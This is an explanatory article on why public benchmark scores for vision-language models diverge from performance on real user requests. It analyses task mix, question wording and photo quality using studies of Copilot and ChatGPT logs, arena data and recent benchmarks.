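# Public benchmarks and real use of multimodal models: why they diverge, and how datasets of user conversations try to close the gap

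## Benchmarks, user traffic and what it means for them to diverge

A multimodal model handles more than one medium. The main kind is the vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, someone might send a chatbot a photo of a receipt and ask how to split the bill. People usually compare these models on public benchmarks, which are released sets of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can test a new model and compare its result with older ones. User traffic consists of the requests, including images, that people send to a deployed assistant. Leaderboard readers tend to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of how well a model will handle user traffic. The accuracy of that forecast depends on how much the benchmark differs from user traffic, and in what ways.

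Single items already look quite different. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,217 multiple-choice questions about pictures, such as "How many apples are there in the image?", with the options 4, 3, 2 and 1. The test software asks the model this question four times, rotating the options, and the model gets the point only if it answers correctly every time. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 harder questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, 94% of them multiple choice.

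*WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes an image of a half-filled sudoku grid that a user uploaded to its chat site. The user asked for the first row as text, with a space between cells and a 0 for each empty one. The request has no answer options, and the user sets the output format. Someone writing test questions from a list of abilities would probably never think of this task. All three models whose answers the paper shows fell short on it.

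Tests with fixed answers came first. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) released about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images and noted that the task suits automatic scoring because many answers are only a few words long. Later tests mostly kept the fixed answers but were harder; the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) likens MMMU to a qualifying exam. Arenas for images, websites where users put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, appeared from 2024, though a forerunner, LVLM-eHub, was already running in 2023. WildVision was one such arena, and in *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) released 230,000 conversations from another. By 2026 researchers were publishing studies of company logs. In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) used automatic summaries to analyse 42,617 image-upload sessions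 from Microsoft Copilot and 23,413 from ChatGPT, and compared them with 253 benchmarks. The users' requests included translating a Spanish menu into English and fixing syntax errors in a C function.

### The gap in two parts

Suppose someone sorts all requests into tasks, such as answering a question or writing code. Each task has a share, w, of the benchmark and a share of user traffic; these shares are the task mix. On each task the model also has an average score, a, which may differ between benchmark items and real requests. The overall score in either setting is then the sum of w × a over the tasks. Divergence is the difference between the two overall scores, and it splits exactly in two:

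> score in use − score on benchmark = Σ (w_use − w_bench) × a_bench + Σ w_use × (a_use − a_bench)

To see why, imagine a halfway case that has the users' mix of tasks but the benchmark's version of each task. The model's score there is Σ w_use × a_bench. The first term is the difference between the benchmark score and this halfway score, which comes only from the task mix. The second term is the difference between the halfway score and the score in real use. It covers everything that differs within a task, such as a blurred photo in place of a clean scan, a question that leaves out half the context, or a scoring rule that checks for the letter C when the user needed a usable paragraph. Demographers have used this kind of split since the 1950s to compare average rates between populations.

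The designers set the benchmark shares using methods that make sense for an exam but don't involve counting what people ask. Liu and colleagues divided MMBench into 20 abilities and aimed for roughly equal numbers of questions in each, with at least 125 per ability. Yue and colleagues started from common university majors and kept those in which images matter. They left out law and linguistics because they could not find enough problems with pictures, and later dropped the roughly 10% of collected questions they judged very easy.

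The use shares have to come from logs. Ye and colleagues compare benchmark shares and use shares directly with a supply-to-demand ratio, which is the share of benchmark tasks that need a given pair of capabilities divided by the share of user sessions that need the same pair. A ratio of 1 means that benchmarks and users give the pair equal weight. An evaluator could then reweight a model's benchmark scores to match the use shares. This would remove the first term of the formula but leave the second, which is harder to measure because users' requests don't come with reference answers.

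*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of how weighting alone can mislead. A bridge has alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, and the long spans sag. An engineer who averages over spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. If an AI model's weak regions are wide, like the long spans, users land in them more often than a count of regions would suggest. The example is theoretical, so it shows a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

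One caution about the split is that it depends on the list of tasks. Suppose users ask about charts more often than the benchmark does, and models find charts hard. With "answering a question" as a single task, this difference falls into the second term. If the analyst makes "reading a chart" a task of its own, the same points move into the first. The total gap stays put. So a claim that task mix accounts for so many points of the gap only means something alongside the task list that produced it. (Taking the two steps in the opposite order can also shift points between the terms.)

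### How a ranking can reverse

The figures in this table are invented. For simplicity, each model scores the same on each task in real use as on the benchmark, so the second term is zero.

| | Benchmark share | Use share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 80% | 40% | 90 | 84 |
| Writing a document | 15% | 40% | 60 | 72 |
| Writing code | 5% | 20% | 50 | 60 |
| **Average, benchmark shares** | | | **83.5** | **81.0** |
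| **Average, use shares** | | | **70.0** | **74.4** |

Model A leads Model B by 2.5 points on the benchmark but trails it by 4.4 in real use. Both score lower in use because users bring more of the tasks that both handle poorly. The ranking reverses because A's score falls by 13.5 points and B's by only 6.6.

Moving from the benchmark's task mix to the users' mix changes B's lead over A by Σ (w_use − w_bench) × (B's score − A's score). In the example, question answering contributes 2.4 points, documents 3.0 and code 1.5, for a total of 6.9. If documents and code keep their three-to-one ratio, B goes ahead once question answering falls below about 66% of requests, which is well above its actual share among users.

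The second term, left out so far, can change the ranking when it differs between the models. If users' photos are poor and this lowers both models' question-answering scores by 10 points, each loses 4 points overall and B still leads, 70.4 to 66.0. If instead B scores 20 points lower on real document requests than on benchmark ones, while A's scores stay the same, B drops to 66.4 and A leads with 70.0, so correcting only the task mix would have picked the wrong model.

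Changing the mix of tasks cannot reverse the ranking of two models if one is better at every task. That model's overall lead is a weighted average of its leads on each task, which are all positive, so reweighting can change the size of the lead but not its sign. If the model leads by the same margin on every task, say 5 points, its overall lead is 5 points under any mix, because the tasks' shares add up to one.

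Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a related result with weights over difficulty instead of task. If one model beats another under the intended spread of difficulty, the benchmark must also rank it higher when its lead is larger than the product of how quickly that lead can change as questions get harder and the distance between the benchmark's spread of difficulty and the intended one. A moderate mismatch therefore does not change the order when one model is clearly better. Sun and colleagues also compared 25 language-model benchmarks with an even spread of difficulty, and 10 of them were off by at least a tenth of the full range. They chose the even spread as a neutral default, so the figure does not measure how far those benchmarks are from real requests.

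All this assumes that every model receives the same mix of requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example about writing emails in text chat to show what can happen otherwise. Two models get 100 users each, who start with routine requests, and both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time. On difficult requests, the weaker model succeeds 30% of the time and the stronger one 70%. The stronger model's drafts are often excellent, which encourages people to come back with something harder. For each model, 90 users continue, and 80 of them bring the stronger model a difficult request, compared with 10 for the weaker. In this second round, the stronger model succeeds 72.2% of the time and the weaker 83.3%. Over both rounds, the stronger model averages about 81% and the weaker about 87%, although the stronger is at least as good on each kind of request.

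The algebra above still holds, but the stronger model has a different w_use. Li's point matters most for live experiments that assign different users to different models. Giving both models the same requests avoids the problem, but it doesn't capture how a better model changes what people ask for.

### From mismatch to misleading rankings

A common argument runs: benchmarks do not match traffic, so their rankings mislead. Written out in full, it needs more than that.

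1. The benchmark's task mix differs from that of user traffic.
2. The ranking rests on an overall average, and people use it to choose a model for their own requests.
3. Models' relative strengths vary by task, by enough that a change of mix can reorder them.
4. So the model at the top of the ranking may not be the best one for users.

The short version of the argument leaves out the claim about relative strengths, and without it the conclusion does not follow from the mix. A benchmark could consist entirely of apple-counting and still rank models correctly for every other purpose, if the models that count apples best were also best at everything else. (The ranking might still mislead through the second term of the formula, but that is a separate argument and needs separate evidence.)

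There is decent evidence that vision-language models differ in their relative strengths. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 13 document tasks and found a mean correlation of +0.66 between scores on different tasks. With the effect of each model's overall quality removed, the correlation fell to +0.09, and models that were good at transcribing a page tended to be worse at extracting its meaning. Random noise would also produce a correlation this low. But tasks from the same family stayed correlated after the adjustment, which noise would not explain, so at least part of the remaining variation looks like real specialisation.

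In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on four kinds of question about organisms, from naming the species to telling whether two photos show the same animal. Ability on one kind of question carried over to the others only for the strongest models, so a different mix of questions would be more likely to reorder the middle of the ranking than the top.

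The make-up of a test suite can change how models rank, even without new tasks. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, collected scores for 51 models on 12 visual benchmarks of spatial and robotic skills. Two pairs of benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, so the plain average in effect counted those skills twice. Merging each pair into one column moved 22 of the 51 by three or more places, including GPT-4o, which rose nine.

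Arena rankings also vary with the type of request. Chou and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked lower on categories that require reading text in the image, such as homework and diagrams, than it did overall. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the overall ranking of 53 models in text-only chat with their ranking in each category of request. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.60 for data processing to over 0.93 for applied engineering and a couple of other categories. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues also built an interface that lets users set their own category weights and see how the ranking changes.

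However, some studies find that much of the difference between models reflects general ability. In text-only work, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. If the same were true of vision-language models on everything users ask for, a mismatch between benchmark tasks and user requests would have little effect on rankings.

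These figures may be less reassuring than they seem, for two reasons. First, the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure cover exam knowledge, mathematics and short programs, all of which software can check, and none involves writing a document for someone. Second, the share attributed to general ability tends to grow as the models in the sample vary more in ability. Almost any test will separate weak models from strong ones, but someone choosing a model is usually comparing three or four that are close. For Navasardyan and Davtyan's visual benchmarks, the corresponding share was 55%.

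The missing premise seems to hold for models of similar overall strength, but it fails when one model is far ahead. A mismatch in task mix is unlikely to hide a large difference in quality, but it could easily determine which of two close competitors ranks higher.

### Contamination and saturation

Divergence from real use is often confused with two other complaints about benchmarks. The first is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. In the invented example, if 10 of Model A's 90 points on question answering came from leaked items, A would score 80 on fresh questions of the same kind. Its benchmark average would then be 75.5, and B would lead on the benchmark too. Fresh questions like these would remove A's false lead without bringing the task mix any closer to real use. In the two-part formula, a leak inflates a_bench, so it shows up in the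 second term and can be mistaken for a difference in wording or image quality.

Benchmark makers take precautions against test questions appearing in training data. Yue and colleagues told their annotators to prefer questions whose answers are printed separately, for instance at the back of the textbook. Lu and colleagues planned a hidden test set that they would keep updating, because even questions from real users can leak into training data once published.

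A benchmark is saturated when scores have bunched up near the maximum. If A and B both scored 98 on question answering, 80% of the benchmark would no longer distinguish them. B would lead by 2.3 points on the benchmark and by 6.8 in use. The benchmark would still rank them correctly, but it would show only a third of the gap in use, and on a small test a 2.3-point lead could be noise. Among the 12 benchmarks that Navasardyan and Davtyan collected, CV-Bench had the highest mean score, 81.7, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points across models, compared with 18.1 for RefSpatial-Bench, which had a mean of 29.9.

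Making a benchmark harder fixes saturation but may not bring it any closer to user traffic. On the document benchmark of Gabburo and colleagues, for example, the best model averages 69.0 and only eight of the 45 models reach 65, so there is plenty of room for improvement. But the requests are synthetic. A language model wrote most of them for 13 tasks that the researchers had picked in advance, using invented personas to vary the style.

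## What people ask of images and what benchmarks test

Ye and colleagues' study of Copilot and ChatGPT sessions is the most detailed public count of what people want from images. Its main sample is a random selection of Copilot sessions from consumer accounts in August and September 2024. The study used ChatGPT sessions from November 2024 and January 2025 to check some of the findings, but these are less suited to the question. All the ChatGPT users were on desktop computers in the United States, and the records don't distinguish images users uploaded from images the model made.

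The count gives values for the use shares in the two-part formula, at least for one assistant at one time. These values depend heavily on how private conversations are labeled.

### From conversation to label

The researchers had no access to the images, so their analysis started from the transcripts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote two summaries of each session, of at most 50 words each. One described what the user wanted to achieve, and the other described what the assistant had to do with the image. All later steps used only these summaries, an arrangement called eyes-off analysis.

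The same model then built a list of capabilities. It started with a few categories from earlier benchmarks, such as recognition and spatial awareness, and revised them over 50 batches of 200 sessions. The final list has ten:

- **Recognition:** identifying and describing what is in the picture
- **Text extraction:** reading printed or handwritten text in it
- **Spatial awareness:** working out positions and layouts
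- **Knowledge:** supplying facts and context
- **Reasoning:** drawing inferences and solving problems
- **Data analysis:** finding trends and figures in charts and tables
- **Document processing:** extracting or reformatting the contents of forms, contracts and the like
- **Text generation:** writing, summarising and translating
- **Code generation:** writing or fixing programs
- **Image generation and editing:** making or changing pictures

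Starting from benchmark categories makes the later comparison with benchmarks easier. But a kind of request that no benchmark maker thought of could be sorted into one of the ten categories and go unnoticed.

Ye and colleagues reran this step six times on the Copilot data, three times with a limit of ten categories and three times with a limit of 20. No run produced more than ten, but the lists varied, and one had only eight categories, with none for data analysis. Two researchers merged the lists by hand into the final one. Code appeared as a category in five of the six Copilot runs but in none of the three runs on ChatGPT data. This inconsistency matters because some of the study's most striking results concern code.

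GPT-4o-mini then assigned each session a primary capability from the fixed list and, in some cases, a secondary one. Two people independently labelled 200 of the same summaries. The model's labels matched theirs with F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two annotators' score with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.78. In about 96% of sessions, the model and the annotator shared at least one label.

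That sounds reassuring, but the comparison with benchmarks uses pairs of labels, so both need to be right. No session has more than two labels, so the F1 score and the 96% together imply that model and annotator agreed completely in at most about 59% of sessions. The summaries themselves seem to lose little. When the model labelled 200 full transcripts instead of summaries, its F1 score against human labels was 0.85 rather than 0.80. (Nobody saw the images in this check either.)

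### What the sessions contain

About 74% of the Copilot sessions received two labels. The most common pair was knowledge with text generation, in 3,563 sessions, followed by recognition with reasoning, in 3,437. The ten most common pairs cover 48% of all sessions. The labels don't capture longer chains of work, because a request to read a table, calculate something from it and write a report still gets only two.

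The paper's totals for single capabilities are too inconsistent to give reliable shares. It reports two sets, both described as counting primary and secondary labels, but text extraction has 7,136 sessions in one and 3,804 in the other. In the first set, text generation has 3,072 sessions, fewer than the 3,563 that pair it with knowledge. That set may count only primary labels, but this wouldn't explain why text extraction is lower in the other set. The pair counts are the same in both places where the paper gives them.

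An uploaded image doesn't necessarily make a task visual. Two annotators judged whether the tasks in 200 sessions could reasonably be done from text alone, and on average they thought 30% could not. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 36%. In many of the other sessions, people may have uploaded the image for convenience. Ye and colleagues note that people often upload pictures of code, web markup and spreadsheets, and suggest that a screenshot saves them retyping.

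Requests seem to depend on the image more often in image editing. *What to Edit Next* (2026), a paper on suggesting follow-up edits in chat systems, analyses 100,000 pairs of consecutive requests from image-generation conversations. A pattern-matching program classed 80.1% of the follow-up requests as dependent on the image, meaning that they added something concrete that was missing from the previous request and needed the latest picture to make sense. At least 23.9% concerned a specific object already in the picture. The 30% and 80% figures differ partly because the first is based on human judgement of whole sessions and the second on word patterns in single requests. Another reason is probably that someone adjusting a picture needs the model to see it, while someone with a screenshot of an error message could have pasted the text.

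### Requests set against benchmark tasks

Ye and colleagues took their 253 benchmarks from a survey's online catalogue, last updated in May 2026. GPT-5.4 split them into 1,173 tasks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then separately labeled which tasks used still images and which of the ten capabilities each task needed. A third model settled disagreements, which affected 58% of the tasks both had labeled as image tasks. Removing tasks without still images and 17 very broad tasks left 866.

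The supply-to-demand ratio divides each capability pair's share of benchmark tasks by its share of user sessions. For example, knowledge with text generation appears in 3,563 of 42,617 sessions (8.4%) but only 16 of 866 benchmark tasks (1.8%). Its ratio is 0.22, so benchmarks give the pair about a fifth of the weight that users do. The table shows the ten most common pairs.

| Pair of capabilities | Share of sessions | Benchmark tasks | Share of tasks | Ratio |
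|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge + text generation | 8.4% | 16 | 1.8% | 0.22 |
| Recognition + reasoning | 8.1% | 218 | 25.2% | 3.12 |
| Knowledge + recognition | 7.8% | 85 | 9.8% | 1.26 |
| Recognition + text generation | 5.4% | 89 | 10.3% | 1.91 |
| Knowledge + reasoning | 5.0% | 83 | 9.6% | 1.92 |
| Code generation + recognition | 3.9% | 3 | 0.3% | 0.09 |
| Data analysis + recognition | 2.7% | 9 | 1.0% | 0.39 |
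| Text extraction + recognition | 2.3% | 40 | 4.6% | 2.00 |
| Text extraction + text generation | 2.1% | 8 | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| Code generation + reasoning | 2.0% | 2 | 0.2% | 0.11 |

Five of the ten pairs have a ratio below 1. Together they make up 19% of sessions but at most 4.4% of benchmark tasks.

Raising the weight of these five pairs from 4.4% to 19% could change the order of two closely ranked models. Suppose a ranking averages scores over all 866 tasks, and Model B's lead over Model A is 10 points larger on the five pairs than on the other tasks. The new weights would improve B's position relative to A by about 1.5 points. To overturn a five-point lead, that 10-point difference would have to be about 34 points. This estimate is rough because it treats all the other tasks as one block and ignores differences within each pair.

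### Where the tests stop

Such differences within a pair can be large. In sessions that combined knowledge with text generation, Copilot users asked for a full set of exam questions for a software engineering syllabus, or for a completed mental health case worksheet with suggested interventions. The matching benchmark tasks include explaining a financial trend or the answer to a science question. Ye and colleagues say these tasks require only a short explanation. That is mostly fair, although one of their own examples is writing an endoscopy report.

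The gap is widest for code. One user wanted a fantasy cricket game in Python, with mockup images to guide its screens, database and scoring. Another wanted a web application for selling medical products, based on interface designs and a list of features. In the benchmarks that Ye and colleagues matched to these requests, the model has to write the code behind a chart or plot. For code generation with reasoning, the two matching tasks are working out what pictured code does and editing a web page's styling to match a screenshot. Someone who uploads a game mockup needs a running program whose parts work together, and a test of redrawing a plot reveals little about whether a model can build one.

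The pattern is weaker for data tasks. Benchmarks test whether models can tell what a chart or scientific figure shows, while users wanted models to calculate profit margins and returns on investment from tables, or to use a chart of their spending to advise them on where to save money. For text extraction and generation, users wanted eBay titles that fit within a character limit and emails announcing an event. The eight matching benchmark tasks include translating classical Chinese and captioning photos that contain text.

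A high ratio doesn't guarantee a good match either. Recognition with reasoning has by far the most benchmark tasks, and many user requests in this pair look like exam questions, such as calculating the impedance of a circuit from its diagram. But the benchmark examples include solving abstract pattern puzzles, counting objects and moving things around in a simulated environment, and all of these count as covering the circuit problem. In the two-part formula, the mismatch would appear in the second term, because very different tasks share one label.

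### Reasons to doubt the ratio

A session can have at most two labels and therefore belong to only one pair, while a benchmark task can have up to four labels and belong to as many as six pairs. This inflates the supply side, so a ratio of 1 doesn't quite mean equal weight. The ten pairs in the table account for 48% of sessions but for the equivalent of 64% of benchmark tasks. If each side's shares are recalculated within these ten pairs, knowledge with recognition falls from 1.26 to 0.94, and code generation with recognition from 0.09 to 0.07. The low ratios remain low after this correction, and if anything the shortages are slightly worse than they look in the table. Ye and colleagues describe any ratio of at least 1 as "strong" coverage, but that description is less secure because a ratio slightly above 1 can fall below it after the correction.

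Labelling errors probably matter more for pairs with very few tasks. The figure of 0.09 is based on only three tasks, so ten overlooked ones would have raised it to about 0.4. The paper also cites Design2Code, a benchmark for generating web front ends, but names only ChartX and Plot2Code as matches for this pair. Web2Code, a dataset for turning web pages into code, appears in the comparison as a test of understanding screenshots. Neither case proves an error, because the paper lists only some of the matching tasks, but both suggest that 0.09 is better read as "very few" than as a precise quantity.

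The ratio also ignores how much people rely on each benchmark. A well-known exam such as MMMU has no more weight per task than a benchmark that nobody has used since publication. A claim that rankings are misleading should be based on the weights in the averages that people consult. If developers mostly report the same ten or so benchmarks, the real imbalance could be much larger or smaller than it appears in the catalogue. The ratio is a fairly direct measure of where benchmark makers have put their effort.

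If 70% of image sessions could be done from text, text-only writing and coding tests may already cover some of the work that looks untested here. A model that reads screenshots accurately and is good at fixing code should also be good at fixing code in a screenshot. But the 30% figure for sessions that need the image isn't broken down by pair, so it doesn't show how far this holds for code or writing.

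Ye and colleagues also converted all their task summaries into vectors and trained detectors to spot tasks unlike those in their training data. A detector trained on text-only sessions flagged 76% of image sessions as unfamiliar, while one trained on image sessions flagged 43% of text-only sessions. With a second detection method, code generation and document processing had the highest rates of unfamiliar tasks, and knowledge and text generation were among the lowest. Text benchmarks may therefore be a reasonable substitute for much of the missing writing, but a weaker one for code that starts from an image. However, the detectors compare descriptions of tasks and don't test whether a model's skill carries over from text tasks to image tasks.

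Finally, the comparison sets a benchmark catalogue from 2026 against requests from 2024, soon after Copilot gained its visual features. People who tried to turn a mockup into a working application in 2024 may have given up, so the logs may understate what they wanted. But programmers have since gained agents that read their files directly, so they may have less reason to upload screenshots of code. It's hard to guess which effect is larger. The ChatGPT sample doesn't help much. Ye and colleagues report no supply-to-demand ratios for it, and its most common capability was image generation and editing, partly because its records mix uploaded and generated images.

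### Other counts from 2025 and 2026

Later figures from companies show that image use has grown, but they give much less detail about what people use images for. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT's most popular features* (November 2025) reports OpenAI's list of the top ways people use ChatGPT. The list, which has no percentages, ranks uploading an image first, ahead of searching the web, and generating an image fourth.

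OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia makes up 7.8% of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts, and more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI links the increase in multimedia use to the release of a new image model in April 2026. This fits the idea that people ask for what models can do, but multimedia use had been rising since the start of the year, so the new model may explain only part of the increase.

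The 7.8% can't be compared with the Copilot shares because it includes many requests with no uploaded image and leaves out many that have one. In the data dictionary for an earlier release of these statistics, OpenAI defines multimedia as creating an image, analysing an image, or generating or retrieving other media. An automatic classifier sorts messages by the capability the user is interested in, and translation and programming have their own categories. A request to translate a photographed menu into English would therefore probably count as writing, and a screenshot of broken code as technical help.

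Use of AI Mode, Google's search assistant, has shifted in a similar way. In May 2026, Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* reported that more than one in six queries were non-text, which includes voice and video as well as images. Searches with an image had grown by more than 40% a month since the launch a year earlier, or about 2.7-fold a quarter. Total AI Mode queries had "more than doubled" each quarter, so the share with images has probably risen. Google lists popular topics and keywords for AI Mode in general but doesn't break down image searches by task.

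Diary studies cover far fewer people, but they can show why someone asked about an image. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision participants each started between 4 and 46 conversations with an app that describes images. They often wanted to confirm something, such as that an item was there or that they were wearing a mask correctly. They also used the app to read signs and find their way around in shops and healthcare settings.

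For these users, recognising an object or reading a label is often the whole request. Benchmarks may therefore have about the right number of perception tests for them, or even too few, although such tests look overrepresented compared with Copilot's traffic. Their requests can also take more than one short answer. *Say It My Way* (2026), another diary study with blind users, grouped 286 interactions as short and successful, but also found a cluster of extended ones with a median of 10.5 rounds.

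### Newer benchmarks

Some benchmarks from 2026 require more than a short answer. *MiroEval* (2026) tests deep research agents, which look up information to answer complex questions. It has 100 queries, 65 of them based on patterns from a closed internal test with users and rewritten to protect privacy. Thirty of these are multimodal. They are much closer to what Copilot users wanted done from their documents, though 30 queries are a small sample for comparing models.

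*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tests whether a model can use information from images in tasks that involve calling software tools. A simulated user sends the images at set points in a script. This user can't see them and has instructions never to supply a name or number, even if the assistant says it can't read the picture. Misreading an image can therefore cause errors in the later steps, as it could for someone who wants a budget calculated from a photographed table.

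*SnapBench* (2026) addresses the task mix more directly. Its 1,145 queries cover six domains in proportion to how often people take photos in each and ask about them. A model wrote the questions and had to produce one short question per image that named the object's category. SnapBench therefore copies the mix of subjects, but all its requests have the same simple form.

If demand stayed at its 2024 level, only 32 more tasks would bring code generation with recognition up to a ratio of 1, and 62 would do the same for knowledge with text generation. But Ye and colleagues count kinds of task, not individual questions, so a benchmark with one task and a thousand carefully checked questions would add just one to the count. Thirty-two more plot-redrawing tasks would raise the first ratio to 1 without helping the person with the cricket game.

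## How users' questions and photographs differ from test items

A benchmark can include the right task but leave out what makes it hard in practice. MMBench's apple-counting question names the object to look for, whereas someone on a Korean forum posted a photo of a ceiling and asked "How do I remove this?", meaning a metal fitting left behind by a hook.

Differences like this belong to the second term of the two-part formula. Measuring them requires an experiment that keeps the task the same and changes only the wording or only the picture.

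### Questions that leave things out

An under-specified question omits information needed to answer it and leaves the image or context to supply it. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this lowers models' performance. Their benchmark, HAERAE-Vision, has 653 questions with images from nine Korean online communities, on subjects such as games, wildlife, household repairs and code. GPT-5.1, using web search, wrote a second version of each question that states what the user left out, and three people checked all the rewrites against the images.

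In one pair, the user asks, "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" The rewrite adds the name of the game, Genshin Impact, and of the character whose quest features the dragons.

Each question has a checklist of one to five points, based on an answer from the community. For a photo of a worm-like sea creature, the response has to name the species and explain that it is a snail. GPT-5 Mini, acting as a model judge, gives each point 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The overall score is the average over questions of each question's average mark:

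> S = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ]

Here N is the number of questions, mᵢ is the number of points on question i's checklist, and rᵢⱼ is the mark for point j. A question with one point therefore counts as much as a question with five.

Choi and colleagues ran 45 models on the original questions, and none reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.5% and GPT-5 scored 48.0%. These scores don't estimate how often models fail Korean users, because the selection removed questions that older models answered well.

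Six of the models also answered the rewrites, and all six improved by 7.8 to 21.7 points. GPT-5 rose from 48.0 to 57.6, and GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, from 21.2 to 43.0. Newer models have since replaced all six and would probably score higher on both versions, but they wouldn't necessarily gain as much from the rewrites.

Two of the models also answered both versions with web search.

| | Original | Original + search | Rewrite | Rewrite + search |
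|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 56.7 |

Letting GPT-5 search with the original wording added 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 from rewriting the questions. Choi and colleagues conclude that search can't make up for what users leave unsaid, since a question like "How do I do this?" contains nothing worth searching for. That is plausible, but the comparison favours rewriting because the rewritten questions already include the results of some searches. GPT-5.1 could search while writing them, and the human checkers searched again to correct its mistakes. The margin is also only 2.0 points for each model. The paper's standard errors cover only repeat runs on the same 653 questions, and a different set could give a different margin.

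GPT-5 gained 11.7 points from searching and rewriting together, less than the 17.1-point sum of their separate gains. The rewrites probably supply some information that a search would have found.

### What the rewrites change besides the wording

Choi and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from "natural query under-specification instead of model capability". But in their tests, rewriting the questions recovered only 9.6 of the 52 points that GPT-5 had lost on the originals, or 18%, and 28% of the points that GPT-5 Nano had lost.

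Full marks may be unrealistic, though, because each checklist is based on one answer. One user asked which microbe had contaminated some bacterial cultures. The checklist has one point for explaining that the growth medium hadn't dried properly and another for advising how to dry it. A model that named a likely microbe would miss both points.

The contrast between wording and capability is also a bit misleading, because working out from a photo what "this" refers to is part of what a good assistant should do. Forum members did so when they answered the original posts. If the photo doesn't make it clear, the best response may be to ask. But the judge gives credit only for covering checklist points, so a model that asks which game the dragons are from would get none, even though a real user could answer in seconds.

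A bigger problem is that the rewrites supply information the model would otherwise have to get from the image. Choi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to include essential details from the image and to make each question answerable without it. GPT-5.1 could also look up names "strongly implied by the original question or associated answer", so some rewrites may contain hints from the reference answer. A model that can't recognise Genshin Impact from a screenshot will struggle with the original dragon question, but once the text names the game, the model only needs to know about the game.

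Whether this is better wording depends on what the user knows. A player knows which game they are playing and could easily have said so. Another user, whose dog had torn off a piece of skirting board, wanted to know where to buy more but didn't know what it was called. A response gets credit on the checklist for supplying the name, so a rewritten question that included it would give away part of the answer.

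The results by subject fit this explanation. Gains were largest in mathematics, science, coding and shopping, where a rewrite can describe a diagram or include an error message or product name. For plants and animals, there was no question on which every model got full marks, with either wording. Those questions often ask for the name, so a rewrite can't include it without giving away the answer.

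Choi and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label each imperfect response with one to three kinds of failure. The share labelled "lack of explicitness" fell from 84.3% to 69.7% after rewriting. But this label means that the response left out facts on the checklist, which also happens when a model doesn't recognise what is in the image. Claude was given the question, reference answer, checklist and response, but not the image, so it had little basis for distinguishing recognition failures from other omissions.

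A cleaner experiment would use four versions of each question, all with the image attached:

| | Model must recognise the content | Text supplies names and visual details |
|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | A: the user's question | B: the same question plus a line saying what the image shows |
| **Clear wording** | C: a rewrite that states the request but adds no names or details | D: the full rewrite |

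For the dragons, version C might be "Does this quest have more baby dragons to find than the three shown here?" Comparing C with A would show the effect of wording, and comparing B with A would show the effect of recognition. Version D would show how much the two effects overlap. Testing D without the image would also help, because if a model did just as well, the rewrite would have made the picture unnecessary. Without these comparisons, the gains of 8 to 22 points are best treated as the combined effect of clearer wording and help with recognition.

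The claim that smaller models gain most from rewritten questions is also weakly supported. It depends heavily on GPT-5 Nano, since GPT-5 Mini gained less than GPT-5. In an English pilot with 100 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, Nano gained the least of four models, at 3.2 points compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for the others. Choi and colleagues attribute the smaller English gains to fewer gaps in cultural knowledge. Stack Exchange also pushes people to write complete questions, so the rewrites may have had less to add.

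Rewriting the questions can change the measured gap between models. In Korean, GPT-5 led Nano by 26.8 points on the original questions but only 14.6 on the rewrites, so a benchmark with tidy questions would understate the difference users see. In English, the lead was slightly larger on the rewrites (18.0 points) than on the originals (16.4).

### Photographs in place of clean files

VizWiz was the first large benchmark built from real users' photographs and questions. Gurari and colleagues released it in 2018 without pictures that had private content. It has over 31,000 questions that blind people recorded on their phones after taking a picture, with ten crowdsourced answers to each question. Many photos are blurred or miss their subject, and more than a quarter of the questions can't be answered from the picture. The people who wrote questions for the 2015 VQA dataset, by contrast, could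 see the image as they wrote.

VizWiz now also includes image captions and labels for photo problems such as blur and poor framing. Its question-answering task still uses one short answer per question, which doesn't fit the longer exchanges in the *Say It My Way* diary study. VizWiz also has no clean pictures of the same scenes, so researchers can't use it to measure how much poor photo quality lowers a model's score.

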